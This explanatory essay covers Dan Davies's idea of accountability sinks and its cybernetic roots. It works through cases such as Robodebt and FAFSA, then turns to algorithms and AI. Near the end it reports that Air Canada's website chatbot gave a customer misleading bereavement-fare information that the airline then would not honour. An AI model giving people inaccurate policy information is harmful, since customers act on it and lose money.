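# Accountability Sinks: Dan Davies's Concept and Its Use for Algorithms and AI

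## Dan Davies's book and the cybernetics behind it

An accountability sink is a decision process with a barrier that prevents feedback from the people affected from changing it. Dan Davies introduced the term in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), a book about why large organisations so often produce results that everyone inside them claims not to want. Davies was a regulatory economist at the Bank of England and then an analyst for several investment banks. His publisher, Profile Books, lists the LIBOR scandal and the collapse of Anglo Irish Bank among the affairs he dealt with.

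The book grew out of a question people kept asking Davies after the 2008 financial crisis, while he was writing a history of financial fraud: why were so few bankers going to jail? The premise was fair. A decade after the crisis, Prospect magazine cited an estimate of more than $320 billion in fines on banks worldwide, but found "vanishingly little personal accountability for bankers". Davies grants that prosecutors had some bad reasons for not bringing cases, but he thinks the main obstacle was legal. A democratic state imprisons people only for intentionally carrying out a specific criminal act, and top executives didn't need to commit one. Davies says they only had to set unrealistic profit targets and underinvest in their legal and compliance departments.

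Davies first planned his book as an indictment of managers. About a year into writing it, he told Salon in *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), he realised that nobody can run a modern industrial economy if an individual has to make, and answer for, every decision. Big organisations need written policies, and sometimes people want a written rule to decide, as when a judge applies the law and sets aside personal prejudice. So Davies needed a way to tell useful procedures from those that exist to shift responsibility. He looked for one in management cybernetics, the study of organisations as systems that process information and regulate themselves, which the British management consultant Stafford Beer developed in the decades after the Second World War.

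Davies therefore argues that an organisation can take decisions that none of its members intended. He writes that a corporation "isn't a conscious being, but it is an artificial intelligence", a line Hachette quotes on its audiobook page. Such a system copes only while it can take in enough information about the world to respond to it. Davies argues that from the 1970s on, pressure from shareholders and heavy borrowing led companies, and then governments, to attend to prices and returns and ignore most other things. By 2008 they had cut too much of their capacity to keep the economy under control. He told Salon that rebuilding accountability as such matters less than rebuilding the feedback link, the channel through which the results of a decision reach someone able to change it.

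### From gunsights to complaints desks

Cybernetics began in the 1940s, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener was trying to build a gun sight that would track aircraft automatically. Davies says in Patrick McKenzie's podcast episode *Balancing control and chaos, with Dan Davies* that Wiener realised the same quantity passed from radar to operator to motors to sight, although the physical process differed at every stage. That quantity was information, and by following it an engineer could analyse the whole apparatus without studying the physics of each part.

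Davies contrasts the result with economics. When supply and demand fall out of balance, prices move and tend to bring them back. A controller and the thing it controls have no such tendency, so somebody has to work constantly to keep them matched. The early cyberneticians called this matched state homeostasis. A living human body, for example, stays at about 37 degrees by constantly using energy, and it reaches equilibrium with the temperature of the room only after death.

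In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby derived the law of requisite variety, which describes how much control a controller can exert. Variety means the number of distinct states a system can take, or of distinct responses a controller can make. Ashby imagined a game in which one player, the disturbance, picks a row of a table. The other player, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they cross is the outcome.

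Suppose a company receives eight kinds of complaint and allows its staff two scripted replies. Each letter below stands for one way a case can end.

| Kind of complaint | Outcome under reply A | Outcome under reply B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | e |
| 2 | b | f |
| 3 | c | g |
| 4 | d | h |
| 5 | e | a |
| 6 | f | b |
| 7 | g | c |
| 8 | h | d |

If staff send reply A to the first four kinds of complaint and reply B to the other four, they end up with four outcomes, a to d, and no policy can produce fewer. No letter occurs twice in a column, so two kinds of complaint that get the same reply must end differently. Each outcome can therefore cover at most two kinds, one under each reply, and eight kinds lead to at least 8/2 = 4 outcomes. Measured in bits, the complaints have a variety of 3 and the replies a variety of 1, so the outcomes have a variety of at least 3 − 1 = 2. Ashby's general form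 is V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses), where V is variety in bits. If only outcome a satisfies the customer, at least six of the eight kinds of complaint end badly, whichever replies the staff choose.

This all assumes that, under any one reply, different complaints lead to different outcomes. Often they don't, since a refund may settle two kinds of complaint equally well. Ashby allows for this. If every outcome appears k times in each column, the floor drops by a further log k. With k = 2, the company could get down to two outcomes (3 − 1 − 1 = 1 bit). A raw count of complaints can therefore make a company's task look harder than it is.

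Staff also have to know which complaint they are facing. If they send everyone reply A, all eight outcomes come back, however many other replies are available. Ashby concluded more generally that a regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. This may be the most useful point in the theory for Davies's purposes, because it ties control to feedback. If a company has no way of hearing which remedy a customer needs, having a hundred remedies is no more useful than having one.

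The Cybernetics Society records Ashby's slogan for the law as "only variety can destroy variety". Ashby wrote that, by this law, Hitler's power to regulate Germany amounted to that of one man, although people commonly say that Hitler had total control over the country.

### Beer's five systems

Managers' most common complaint is that they receive too much information. One person can't respond to everything that happens in a large firm, so managers have to discard most of the information. They read totals and averages, which leave out whatever the firm has chosen not to measure. But discarding information doesn't make the world simpler, and someone further down still has to deal with whatever the manager never hears about.

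Beer arranged this using black boxes, parts of the organisation that others know only by their inputs and outputs. In Davies's example, a treasury secretary who needs to borrow knows that a bond market exists and leaves the trading to traders, who leave settlement to clerks, who leave the wires to a telecoms company. Each box gets what Beer called a resource bargain: it may organise itself as it likes so long as it does its job and stays within an agreed budget, and it passes upward only the cases it cannot handle. The choice of boundaries between boxes matters a great deal. Davies points out that company accounts already result from many such decisions about what counts as revenue or an asset, and that people who take them for plain facts can be badly misled. McKenzie, who has spent years opening black boxes in his work, told Davies that he disagreed with Beer's advice to leave them shut.

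According to Beer, an organisation needs five functions to survive shocks its designers did not foresee. Davies illustrates them with an Elton John cover band, an example that the economist J. Bradford DeLong highlighted in his review of the book for Project Syndicate. The musicians are System 1, operations, and do the work the audience pays for. The conductor is System 2, regulation, and keeps the players from getting in each other's way. The tour manager is System 3, optimisation, and makes the best of the people and money the band has now. The artistic director is System 4, intelligence, and watches for things that do not matter yet, such as a change in what audiences want. Elton John is System 5, identity, and does not have to be present. Because it is an Elton John band, its members do not have to debate whether to learn Wagner.

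The tour manager and the artistic director will come into conflict. According to Nehrlich's (2024) summary of the book, *The Unaccountability Machine, by Dan Davies*, an organisation with too strong a System 4 changes too often to get good at anything, while one with too strong a System 3 stagnates and founders when conditions change. System 5 has to balance the two. Davies connects this with Beer's best-known maxim, that the purpose of a system is what it does. Whoever balances present needs against future ones decides what the organisation does, and those decisions determine its purpose, regardless of its mission statement. The maxim also means that observers should judge a complaints department by what happens to the complaints. It does not imply bad motives. Davies told Nicholas McCay, in *Dan Davies, "The Unaccountability Machine"*, that a system "is not conscious and so does not have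 incentives", though it does have consistent patterns of response.

### Rulebooks and red handles

Rules are an easy way to discard information, because a clerk following a rule can ignore everything about a case that the rule leaves out. Davies argues that every rulebook is therefore a model of the cases its authors expected. For example, a notice saying that staff do not have the combination to the safe is a model of the sort of person who might walk in and ask for it, and "No refunds, no exceptions" is a model of the law on refunds.

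For this he cites the good regulator theorem, which Conant and Ashby (1970) proved in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. They measured a regulator's success by how low it kept the entropy of the outcomes, which is lowest when one outcome is certain. If the best possible regulator sometimes met the same situation with two actions that led to different outcomes, shifting some probability from one action to the other, in whichever direction made the outcomes more lopsided, would lower the entropy, so the regulator would not be the best. In each situation, then, all the actions the best regulator uses must lead to the same outcome, and one can keep a single action and drop the others. This leaves a fixed table from situations to actions, which is all that "model" means in the theorem.

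Davies's claim goes well beyond the theorem. The proof covers only the simplest optimal regulators, so it doesn't apply to a bad rulebook, and Conant and Ashby add that a needlessly complicated regulator may do equally well without being a model. But Davies probably doesn't need the theorem here. Anyone who writes one response for a whole class of cases assumes that those cases are alike in the ways that matter, and that assumption may be false. Conant and Ashby also remark in passing that if the statistics of the system change over time, the best table changes too. This helps Davies more than the theorem does, because it means a rulebook that suited its cases ten years ago can get steadily worse even if nobody changes it.

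Some cases will eventually not fit the rules. For these, Nehrlich quotes a principle of management cybernetics from the book. Organisations should deal with problems as far as possible at the level where they arrive, but they also need channels that cross several levels of management, for shocks that demand immediate change. One example is the Toyota assembly line, which any worker could stop by pulling a red handle. Davies uses the term "red-handle signals" for alarms that bypass the normal hierarchy to report an intolerable outcome to people who can act. McKenzie remembers one from a job at an American office-supplies retailer, which gave every new employee the chief executive's phone number on the first day and assured them that it had never fired anyone for calling it.

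An accountability sink closes off such channels. This spares staff much stress, but nobody higher up learns that the rules no longer fit the world. Davies expects an organisation full of sinks to grow more rigid and fragile until it meets a case that breaks it.

### Is the account circular?

Davies acknowledges that nobody can calculate the capacity a company or a country needs, as an engineer can for a telephone exchange. He borrows a remark from Ben Recht, a control theorist at Berkeley, that every theory of organisation reaches a level of complexity at which "you switch from math to metaphor". At that level, the law of requisite variety compares two enormous numbers that no one can measure. Davies still thinks the theory can be tested by asking whether the system has collapsed. If it has, there was not enough capacity to manage it.

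This is a poor test, because if failure is the only sign of too little capacity, then "it failed because it lacked capacity" adds nothing to "it failed". Ashby's law can't provide a better one, since it is a fact about how one can arrange letters in a table. Ashby himself wrote that it "owes nothing to experiment". Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called it "a limited tautology" and argued that attempts to treat it as an empirical truth ignore a wide class of contrary phenomena. Under the law, too few replies guarantee a spread of outcomes, but a spread can also have other causes. Staff with eight good replies available may send everyone the same one because they are lazy, or because their manager told them to.

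The explanation stops being circular when someone can check the capacity before the failure. In McKenzie's example, applicants for American federal student aid who ran into an unusual problem had to write to a help centre, and some 70,000 emails sat for a year in an inbox that belonged to nobody. The feedback link was literally broken, and one phone call could have established that. Davies's theory works well for cases like this, but his account of 2008 is shakier because no one has a comparable way to inspect the information capacity of an entire economy in advance.

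### Has the world become too complicated?

McKenzie's main quarrel is with the claim that today's institutions are failing because the world has outgrown them. They fail, he objects, at simple things that they used to do well. In the Second World War the United States moved boxes of ammunition to small Pacific islands and kept adequate records of them along very long supply chains. In the Covid pandemic the same country, with far better logistics, lost track of its vaccine vials at once. Hundreds of thousands of items in tens of thousands of places is not an impossible problem, and McKenzie thinks that a junior logistics officer of the 1940s would have had a working plan within two hours. (He also compared the vaccine rollout with the response to the influenza pandemic of the 1910s, then corrected himself in a note, since that response relied mainly on measures other than vaccines.)

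The ammunition example seriously weakens the version of Davies's thesis based only on growing complexity. It is less of a problem for the version he gave Salon, in which companies and governments spent decades cutting middle managers, whom he calls "the brains of the firm". An organisation that has lost much of its capacity may well fail at a task that is no harder than before. But a theory that allows for either rising complexity or falling capacity will fit almost any failure. To support the second explanation, Davies would need to show that the agencies handling the vaccine had lost people or powers that their wartime predecessors had.

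Davies sees the present crisis as one of a series. The number of possible connections in an organisation grows much faster than its headcount. Ten people can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. Companies first respond by hiring more managers and buying better technology, and when that stops working they reorganise. He lists the multidivisional corporation, the conglomerate, the break-up of conglomerates, outsourcing and the leveraged buyout as answers to earlier crises of complexity. He doubts that this crisis will be the first without an answer, particularly as language models, which can condense information, have arrived at the same time.

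The record supports Davies on the narrow point that big organisations have reorganised many times and survived, but the results are less reassuring. He lists leveraged buyouts as a solution, yet holds the debt they piled up partly responsible for the trouble that followed. He is also vague about what should come next. DeLong, who admired the book, complained that it concludes with "typical business-school blather". In the Salon interview, Davies asked for less debt, less deference to shareholders and more ways for people to reach those who make decisions about them. He expected these channels to look different in every system.

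## What makes something an accountability sink

Davies gave McKenzie a two-part definition. A sink starts with a standard process, such as an employee handbook or an algorithm, that makes a decision so that no individual has to. Someone then adds an arrangement that prevents anyone from appealing against the result. Many organisations have only the first part. A library that fines every late borrower the same amount uses a standard process, but it has no sink if the librarian can cancel a fine or pass a complaint to whoever sets it.

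Working Library's *Accountability sinks*, a reading note on the book, quotes Davies's second condition, that a sink "has to break a link", so that what the affected person says cannot alter how the system operates. The note's example is a hotel company that cuts its cleaning staff to improve the accounts. A guest arrives to find no room ready, and the clerk can offer a voucher but not a room. The guest can complain to the clerk, but the complaint never reaches the person who made the cut.

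On the same page of the book, Davies states his law of accountability, that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. This must refer to the power they had while they could still affect the outcome, since courts hold drivers accountable for running someone over even though the drivers can't undo it. The law must also cover the power to change the rule behind a decision. Otherwise managers could escape accountability by writing rules that left them no choice.

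### The bumped passenger

In Davies's main example, which Martin Sustrik's essay *Accountability sinks* quotes at length, an airline bumps a passenger from a flight in favour of someone with more frequent-flyer points. The passenger complains to the gate attendant, who can do nothing, then asks to speak to someone who can, and is told that this is against company policy. Davies remarks that the airline speaks as an anonymous corporation, but the passenger has to reply as if it were a person.

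Davies doesn't describe the rest of the airline, but a plausible version would look like this.

| Person | What they can change | What they hear |
|---|---|---|
| Gate attendant | Nothing that matters to the passenger | The whole complaint |
| Airport duty manager | Perhaps this passenger's seat | Nothing, if policy stops the attendant from calling |
| Head-office staff who wrote the boarding rule | The rule | At best, a monthly total of complaints |
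| Senior executives | The rule, and the route complaints take | Something, if the totals get bad enough |

The people with the most power over the decision hear the least about it. By Davies's law, the attendant is accountable for very little, but is the only person the passenger can reach. One reader of Sustrik's essay thought it fair to shout at attendants anyway, since they are paid to be the company's point of contact and can quit. Another replied that attendants need the money and that being a cog in an annoying machine is a very mild moral compromise. Davies's law supports the second reader's view. Shouting is also unlikely to help, because an angry complaint gets no further up the table than a polite one.

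### Nobody responsible, or nobody within reach?

The publisher's description of the 2025 edition of Davies's book defines sinks as systems that make it "impossible to identify the source of mistakes when they happen". This differs from a broken link. In the airline case, the source of the mistake is easy to identify, because somebody at head office wrote a rule about who loses a seat, but knowing that person's name would not get the passenger onto the flight.

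Davies's own law implies that responsibility has not disappeared in cases like this, because anyone who can rewrite the rule can be accountable for it. A manager who attributes a decision to policy leaves out the people who set that policy. The sink means those people do not have to explain the rule to anyone who could question them and impose consequences.

Davies does not always keep to this reading himself. In *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, he distinguishes sinks that managers create to protect themselves from sinks that come with making decisions on an industrial scale, where the ordinary idea of accountability becomes hard to apply. His example, taken from a book on policy fiascoes by Mark Bovens and Paul 't Hart, is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. An investigator could blame the booster manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, where people disregarded warnings about rubber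 seals in the cold, or poor communication between Thiokol and NASA. Other possible explanations are that NASA had begun to launch unless someone could identify a specific danger, and that it was competing for money with the Star Wars missile-defence programme. Davies thinks these explanations can all be true, and that anyone who wants to know who was really to blame may not get an answer.

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people each contributed a part. It can occur without an accountability sink, as when ten committee members share a decision and all hear from the people it hurts. A sink can also exist when one official, whose name everybody knows, writes a rule and never hears from the people it affects. Using one word for both problems hides a practical difference. An organisation can repair the broken link between decision-makers and the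 people affected, but doing so won't change how many people contributed to the decision.

Secrecy is also distinct from an accountability sink. An airline could print its bumping policy on every ticket and still ignore all objections to it. A restaurant can keep a recipe secret but change it when enough diners send the dish back. Secrecy can, however, help break the link. Sustrik describes a credit company whose cards had room for only 24 characters. Few people had longer names, so the business team chose to reject those applicants rather than redesign the card. The applicants never learned why, so they couldn't object to the actual reason.

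### Squirrels, voting machines and student aid

Davies's most extreme case began on 8 April 1999, when a KLM cargo flight from Beijing brought 440 ground squirrels to Schiphol airport, near Amsterdam, for a buyer in Athens. Their papers did not meet European Union import rules, according to The Irish Times' *440 squirrels destroyed*. The Dutch agriculture ministry ordered them destroyed, and the following Monday staff threw them into an industrial shredder designed for newborn chicks. KLM later called the order unethical but said that its employees had acted "formally correctly".

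Davies argues that the system's only safeguard was a vague hope that staff would disobey an order if it seemed grotesque enough. He thinks it unrealistic to expect people to follow orders 99 times and rebel on the hundredth. The case meets his first condition because a rule about paperwork determined the outcome. It probably meets the second too, because the staff apparently had no red-handle signal to reach an official who could suspend the order.

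The airline followed the rule less blindly than the story suggests, though. KLM said it had tried and failed to find the animals a new home, according to CBS News' *Outrage Despite KLM Apology*. Animal People's *Airport deaths on purpose* (1999) reports that KLM also claimed the exporter had refused to take them back, and that the affair came to light because 30 squirrels escaped across the baggage areas and runways. The public then directed its anger at KLM, which apologised, although only the Dutch authorities could have withdrawn the order.

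The Fox News case fits the definition much less well. After the 2020 American presidential election, the channel repeatedly broadcast false claims that Dominion Voting Systems machines had changed votes. A Working Library recounts Davies's point that nobody at Fox seems to have explicitly decided to lie. Staff understood that they had to keep their audience, and this led to the false claims.

The court record doesn't fit this account well. Chase (2023), in *Murdoch acknowledges some Fox hosts 'endorsed' false election claims*, quotes sworn testimony from Rupert Murdoch, the chairman of Fox's parent company. Asked whether he could have requested that two of Donald Trump's lawyers be kept off the air, Murdoch answered, "I could have. But I didn't." By Davies's law, that makes him accountable. The parent company's lawyers in effect rejected Davies's law as a legal rule, replying that Murdoch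 had never discussed Dominion with the hosts in question and that a mere power to step in was no basis for liability in defamation.

Fox also kept listening to feedback. In a November 2020 memo quoted by Fortune (2023), Murdoch wrote, "We don't want to antagonize Trump further", and he later explained that Trump's followers were probably mostly Fox viewers. The channel responded quickly to its audience but much less to Dominion, the company it was defaming. Dominion had to sue, and Bloomberg Government's *Fox Corp., Murdoch Must Face Election Defamation Payout Suit* reports that Fox agreed to pay it $787.5 million on the eve of the trial in 2023.

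The payment came from the company, and so from its shareholders, some of whom then sued the Murdochs and other directors to recover it. The Delaware Court of Chancery let the suit proceed in December 2024, explaining that a corporation can recover its losses from the people who knowingly caused it to break the law. It did not decide whether the allegations were true. In April 2025 another judge agreed to revisit parts of that ruling, which gave Murdoch a chance to avoid a trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Murdochs Win Round in Court Over Dominion Defamation Settlement* (2025). Fox shows how a company can absorb a penalty before it reaches any person. That is a gap in accountability, but the decision did not come from a standard process, and those with the power to stop the broadcasts knew about them.

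McKenzie's story of the student-aid inbox needs a correction. The 70,000 unread emails existed, but if they concerned the new application form, they can't have waited a year. The Department of Education released the form only on 30 December 2023, and Green and Montague's *Inside the Blunders That Plunged the College Admission Season Into Disarray* described the discovery of the emails in March 2024. So they had waited for weeks, or a little over two months. More than 200 employees, including the head of federal student aid, then read all of them in three days.

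The failure extended beyond one inbox. In *FAFSA*, Emrey-Arras (2024) testified for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that most parents and spouses without a Social Security number had to email identity documents for staff to check by hand. The department had planned for 3,500 manual checks, but about 219,000 people entered the queue. Its estimate had covered only students and parents from three Pacific island states and left out everyone else without a number. In the first five months, nearly three-quarters of calls to the help line went unanswered, and official guidance had staff tell some callers to "try again later".

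Whether this counts as a sink depends on whether neglect can be a barrier. The department opened the inbox to receive messages and then failed to staff it, so nobody designed the blockage. The unanswered telephone is the better example, because the emails held information that officials needed and were not really complaints. Both count as broken links under Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. But the remedy depends on the cause. Officials cleared the inbox within days of noticing it, whereas people who benefit from not hearing complaints have little reason to look for them.

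### Why organisations build them

Davies made the same point to McKenzie about after-sales support. Customers see a broken department, but managers leave it as it is because it solves the problem of angry customers. Other motives are easier to defend. A standard process treats similar cases the same way and saves the effort of thinking each one through. Sustrik adds that it can preserve lessons from past failures, as a pilot's checklist does, even when the person following it has never heard of those failures.

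Davies also considers being blamed for things one can't change among the most psychologically horrible experiences, and he thinks it is the main source of the kind of job stress that damages health. Staff in that position understandably try to divert the blame. Nehrlich calls sinks a feature of organisations rather than a bug, because they save managers' attention.

Most of these benefits, however, come from the standard process and would remain without the barrier. A checklist catches an unlocked door whether or not pilots can report a mistake in the checklist. The barrier adds protection from blame and some peace for managers, but both are available with fewer drawbacks. An airline could let gate attendants rebook passengers, or give them a number to call. Its managers could also have someone sort complaints by cause and investigate the recurring causes.

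Davies warns that the barrier makes an organisation rigid. He borrows an image from Beer, quoted in New Statesman's *The end of accountability* (2024), of a cat with part of its brain disconnected. The cat can still walk, eat the food in front of it and perhaps groom itself, but it cannot generate its own responses to change. An organisation in this condition may look healthy as long as the cases it handles stay the same. Davies gives a university as his example, and Ed Smith, who wrote the review, noted "UK government" in the margin.

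### Sustrik's case for less accountability

Sustrik, who used to work on the team that kept Gmail running, agrees that sinks cause much misery. But he argues that limiting accountability is often what an organisation needs. Tenure makes scientists almost impossible to dismiss, so they can pursue risky research without having to justify it to administrators. Venture capitalists expect founders to try and don't punish them for failing, because they accounted for the risk when they invested.

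Sustrik's best example is the blameless postmortem, the report that Google's engineers write after an outage. They look for causes without blaming anyone, on the theory that people hide problems when they fear punishment. Sustrik compares this with a 1991 runway collision in Los Angeles that killed 35 people. The air traffic controller, Robin Lee Wascher, had cleared a jet to land where another plane was waiting. When she realized her mistake, she went back to the tower and told her supervisor. Nobody punished her, and investigators could focus on the broken radar and other faults that would have led any controller to make the same mistake.

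Several readers objected that Sustrik's examples show people taking responsibility. Wascher volunteered the truth. A doctor in Las Vegas, whom Sustrik also praises, broke the hospital's rules to treat hundreds of gunshot victims after the 2017 mass shooting. Sustrik credits managers at places like Bell Labs with shielding researchers from demands for quick results, but one reader pointed out that such a manager took all the accountability personally, which is the opposite of a sink. In Sustrik's story about Boris Johnson, Johnson told officials to ignore procurement rules during the pandemic and accepted full legal responsibility himself.

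The readers are right about the definition, but Sustrik's examples show that punishment and feedback can work against each other. A blameless postmortem gives up punishment to get a fuller explanation, which people then use to change the system, whereas an accountability sink blocks that change. Tenure differs from a postmortem because it frees scholars from much of the duty to explain themselves as well as from penalties. In venture capital, accountability moves from the founders to the firm that chose them, which has to answer to its own investors.

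Blamelessness also has limits. A reader raised the XZ backdoor, malicious code planted in widely used software, and argued that a blameless inquiry would miss much of the story. Sustrik agreed that relaxing accountability is pointless when an adversary is involved. The reader answered that investigators often don't know at the start whether there is one, and that assuming good intentions is a poor way to find out. Sustrik offered no general rule in reply but observed that organisations tend to relax blame where work is complex and unpredictable and where the people at the top and the bottom want the same thing.

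### The market

Davies and Sustrik both call the market a sink, for different reasons. According to Nehrlich, Davies is thinking of large companies with outside shareholders, where managers say they only did what the market wanted, investors say the managers run the company, and nobody takes responsibility. Sustrik calls the free market "the mother of all accountability sinks" and means it as praise. Entrepreneurs can take large risks because no superior will punish them if they fail, whereas managers in communist economies answered to the party and avoided risk.

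One of his readers thought this was backwards. If a business fails, its owner bears the loss and is also the person who could have run it differently. The reader allowed one exception, externalities, which are harms to people outside a transaction, such as the neighbours of a polluting factory. The reader's analysis of Sustrik's case is better, and Sustrik partly concedes it when he writes that if your company fails, "the blame is yours and yours only".

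It is a weaker objection to Davies, who writes about managers who don't own the companies they run. A chief executive who closes a factory because the market demands it could usually have done something else, at some risk to the share price or the executive's own job. Under Davies's law, that executive remains accountable. Customers can also express dissatisfaction by buying elsewhere, though airline passengers can do so only when another airline flies the route. The market therefore works as an accountability sink mainly for people whose complaints don't affect prices.

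### Smith's objection

Ed Smith doubts that accountability is the right thing to worry about. He uses the word to mean getting the blame, and distinguishes it from liability, which means going to court when things go wrong, and from responsibility, which is vaguer and rests on moral authority. Smith was once chief selector for the England cricket team, and critics complained that selectors weren't accountable when England lost. He thought this was technically true, since selectors didn't bat or bowl, but that they certainly felt responsible. He says the question of accountability never came up when the right people were in the room. Everyone can take on more responsibility at once, whereas blame has to be shared out.

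This describes good colleagues well, but it offers little to someone outside the group. A bumped passenger can't check whether the person who wrote the boarding rule feels responsible, and can do nothing if they don't. Smith's selectors could also pick a different team for the next match, so by Davies's law they were accountable for their choices after all. The disagreement shrinks further if accountability means having to explain a decision to people who can challenge it, rather than just taking the blame. Smith himself complains about the apps that now tell parents whether their child has made the under-11s, because the apps put a "faceless buffer" between decisions and the people who make them.

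## Algorithms and AI systems as accountability sinks

The credit company that rejected applicants with names longer than 24 characters did so without AI. Anyone on its business team could have explained a rejection in one sentence.

A lender that scores applicants by machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from past cases, may be unable to provide such a sentence. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) quotes an AI engineer who said that in ordinary software it is clear that "line 300 in a specific file caused the problem", but that AI systems are probabilistic, which makes it hard to blame anyone.

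In her reading note *Accountability sinks*, Mandy Brown thinks organisations were already good at building sinks and that AI expands the practice. She expects methods that failed to hold corporations to account to fail with algorithms too. She also adds to Davies's law that an accountable person must understand a decision as well as have the power to change it. Her reason is that an account is a story about how something happened, an idea she takes from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. The card company's managers had that power and understanding, but a loan officer looking at an unexplained score may have neither.

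### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996, long before Davies, Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers that keep people from answering for harm involving computers: many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Nissenbaum, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues examine how machine learning changes each barrier.

Machine learning increases the number of people who contribute to a decision. One team may choose the data while others train the model and monitor it in use, and many firms start from a model that another company has trained. Cooper and colleagues think engineers could trace most of the harms these systems cause, but suppliers often refuse independent audits, saying their systems are trade secrets. A bank and its suppliers may then each have part of the explanation for a rejected loan.

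Programmers have long excused bugs as unavoidable, and the excuse is more plausible now, because every useful model makes some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects tumours with 94 per cent accuracy. If a hospital used it on 10,000 patients, about 600 would get a wrong result, and the engineers could tell each of them that the system was performing as promised. The accuracy would still be 94 per cent if most of those 600 belonged to one group that was underrepresented in the training data. The hospital might never discover this pattern unless it heard from those patients and compared their cases.

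Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Developers now encourage this mistake by describing their systems as intelligent. People can also blame mathematics. After critics found bias in its risk-assessment tool, the company Northpointe correctly pointed out that different mathematical definitions of fairness conflict, but someone still had to choose which one to use.

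Ownership without liability means that companies claim property rights in software while their terms of service disclaim responsibility for the harm it does. This barrier is the furthest from Davies's concept, because whether a firm accepts liability does not determine whether it fixes the faults its users report. The problem of many hands can also occur without an accountability sink, as the Challenger case showed. Bugs and scapegoating are closer to Davies's concept, since a customer's complaint often ends when staff say "the computer did it".

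Nissenbaum asked why nobody answers for a harm that has already happened. Davies also asks whether news of that harm can change the next decision. Strict liability, which Cooper and colleagues favour, may help with both problems. It makes a company pay for certain harms even if nobody proves it was at fault, which gives the company a good reason to find out what its software is doing to people.

### Robodebt

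Robodebt was an Australian government scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. A Royal Commission investigated it, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the Commission's overview. The Department of Human Services compared the income people on benefits had declared with the income employers had reported to the tax office. Where the figures differed, it asked the person to explain online. If they didn't, or just confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the employment period the employer had given, which was often a whole year.

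Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly declaring no income. Averaging the earnings over the year gives A$13,000/26 = A$500 for every fortnight, including those without work. If the rules let people earn, say, A$150 a fortnight before losing any benefit, the system would calculate an overpayment for all 13 fortnights on benefits and could add a 10 per cent penalty. But the law based benefits on actual fortnightly income, and government lawyers had raised concerns about averaging in 2014, before the scheme began.

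Before automation, officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacting the person and, if necessary, the employer. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 notices a week. In pilots the year before, only about 40 per cent of people had made contact, so officials could have predicted that most debts would be based on averaging. By late January 2017, 76 per cent of the people who had been through the online system had such debts, 99,404 of them in all.

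The scheme clearly meets the first part of Davies's definition, since a formula decided who owed money. Whether it meets the second part depends on what happened to objections. The overview and later chapters quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* describe this.

| Who objected | What happened |
|---|---|
| People who received the letters | Officials had deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off, and compliance officers had instructions to send people online |
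| The department's own staff, 2016 | Briefings to the minister omitted their concerns |
| The Australian Council of Social Service, December 2016 | Ministers went on defending the scheme |
| The Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2017 | Officials misled him about the legal advice, and he reported that the debts were accurate |
| Tribunal members who ruled that averaging could not prove a debt | The department reworked the individual debt and kept averaging other people's income |
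| Outside solicitors, August 2018 | Officials left their draft advice unfinished and did not act on it |
| Two people who went to the Federal Court, 2019 | The department cut the first debt to nil and settled the second case, and the government stopped relying on averaging alone |

The tribunal rulings are the most telling item because each one gave reason to doubt thousands of other debts, but the department acted only on the case that ruling settled. The tribunal did not publish these first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore.

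But an accountability sink explains only part of this. On 10 January 2017 Alan Tudge, the human services minister, learned that a worker at the benefits agency had told a journalist about incorrect debts. Within 15 minutes Tudge dictated a reply that did not address those debts. The Commission concluded that Tudge knew the scheme was issuing inaccurate debt notices. By then the complaints had reached people with the power to act on them, so under Davies's law those people were accountable for what followed.

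Investigators could name some of them. The news agency AAP reported findings that Kathryn Campbell, who had headed the department, failed to seek legal advice or respond to whistleblowers. According to the Australian Public Service Commission, the Royal Commission referred only current employees for misconduct inquiries, because only they could still face a sanction. The Royal Commission also recommended changing the law so that such inquiries could cover former agency heads.

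The refunds and compensation came from public funds. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that in June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, after a first settlement of about A$112 million.

Robodebt supports Brown's view that AI extends an existing practice. The calculation was long division, which anyone could have checked, but the debt notices didn't show it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) therefore proposed mostly repairs to feedback links, including a clear route to review for people affected by automated decisions, publication of important first-level tribunal rulings, and periods of front-line work for senior officials. It also wanted agencies to publish their algorithms for experts to examine,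 which would matter more for a more complex system.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, on the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36, applied for the discount and spent months emailing the airline without getting a refund.

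In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. He called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was simply part of the website. He also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure its information was accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site over another. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, which interest and fees brought to C$812.02.

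The case fits Nissenbaum's scapegoat better than it fits Davies's definition, because the feedback link worked at least far enough for Moffatt's complaint to reach the airline. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and told Moffatt the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt had to go to the tribunal because the airline would not pay.

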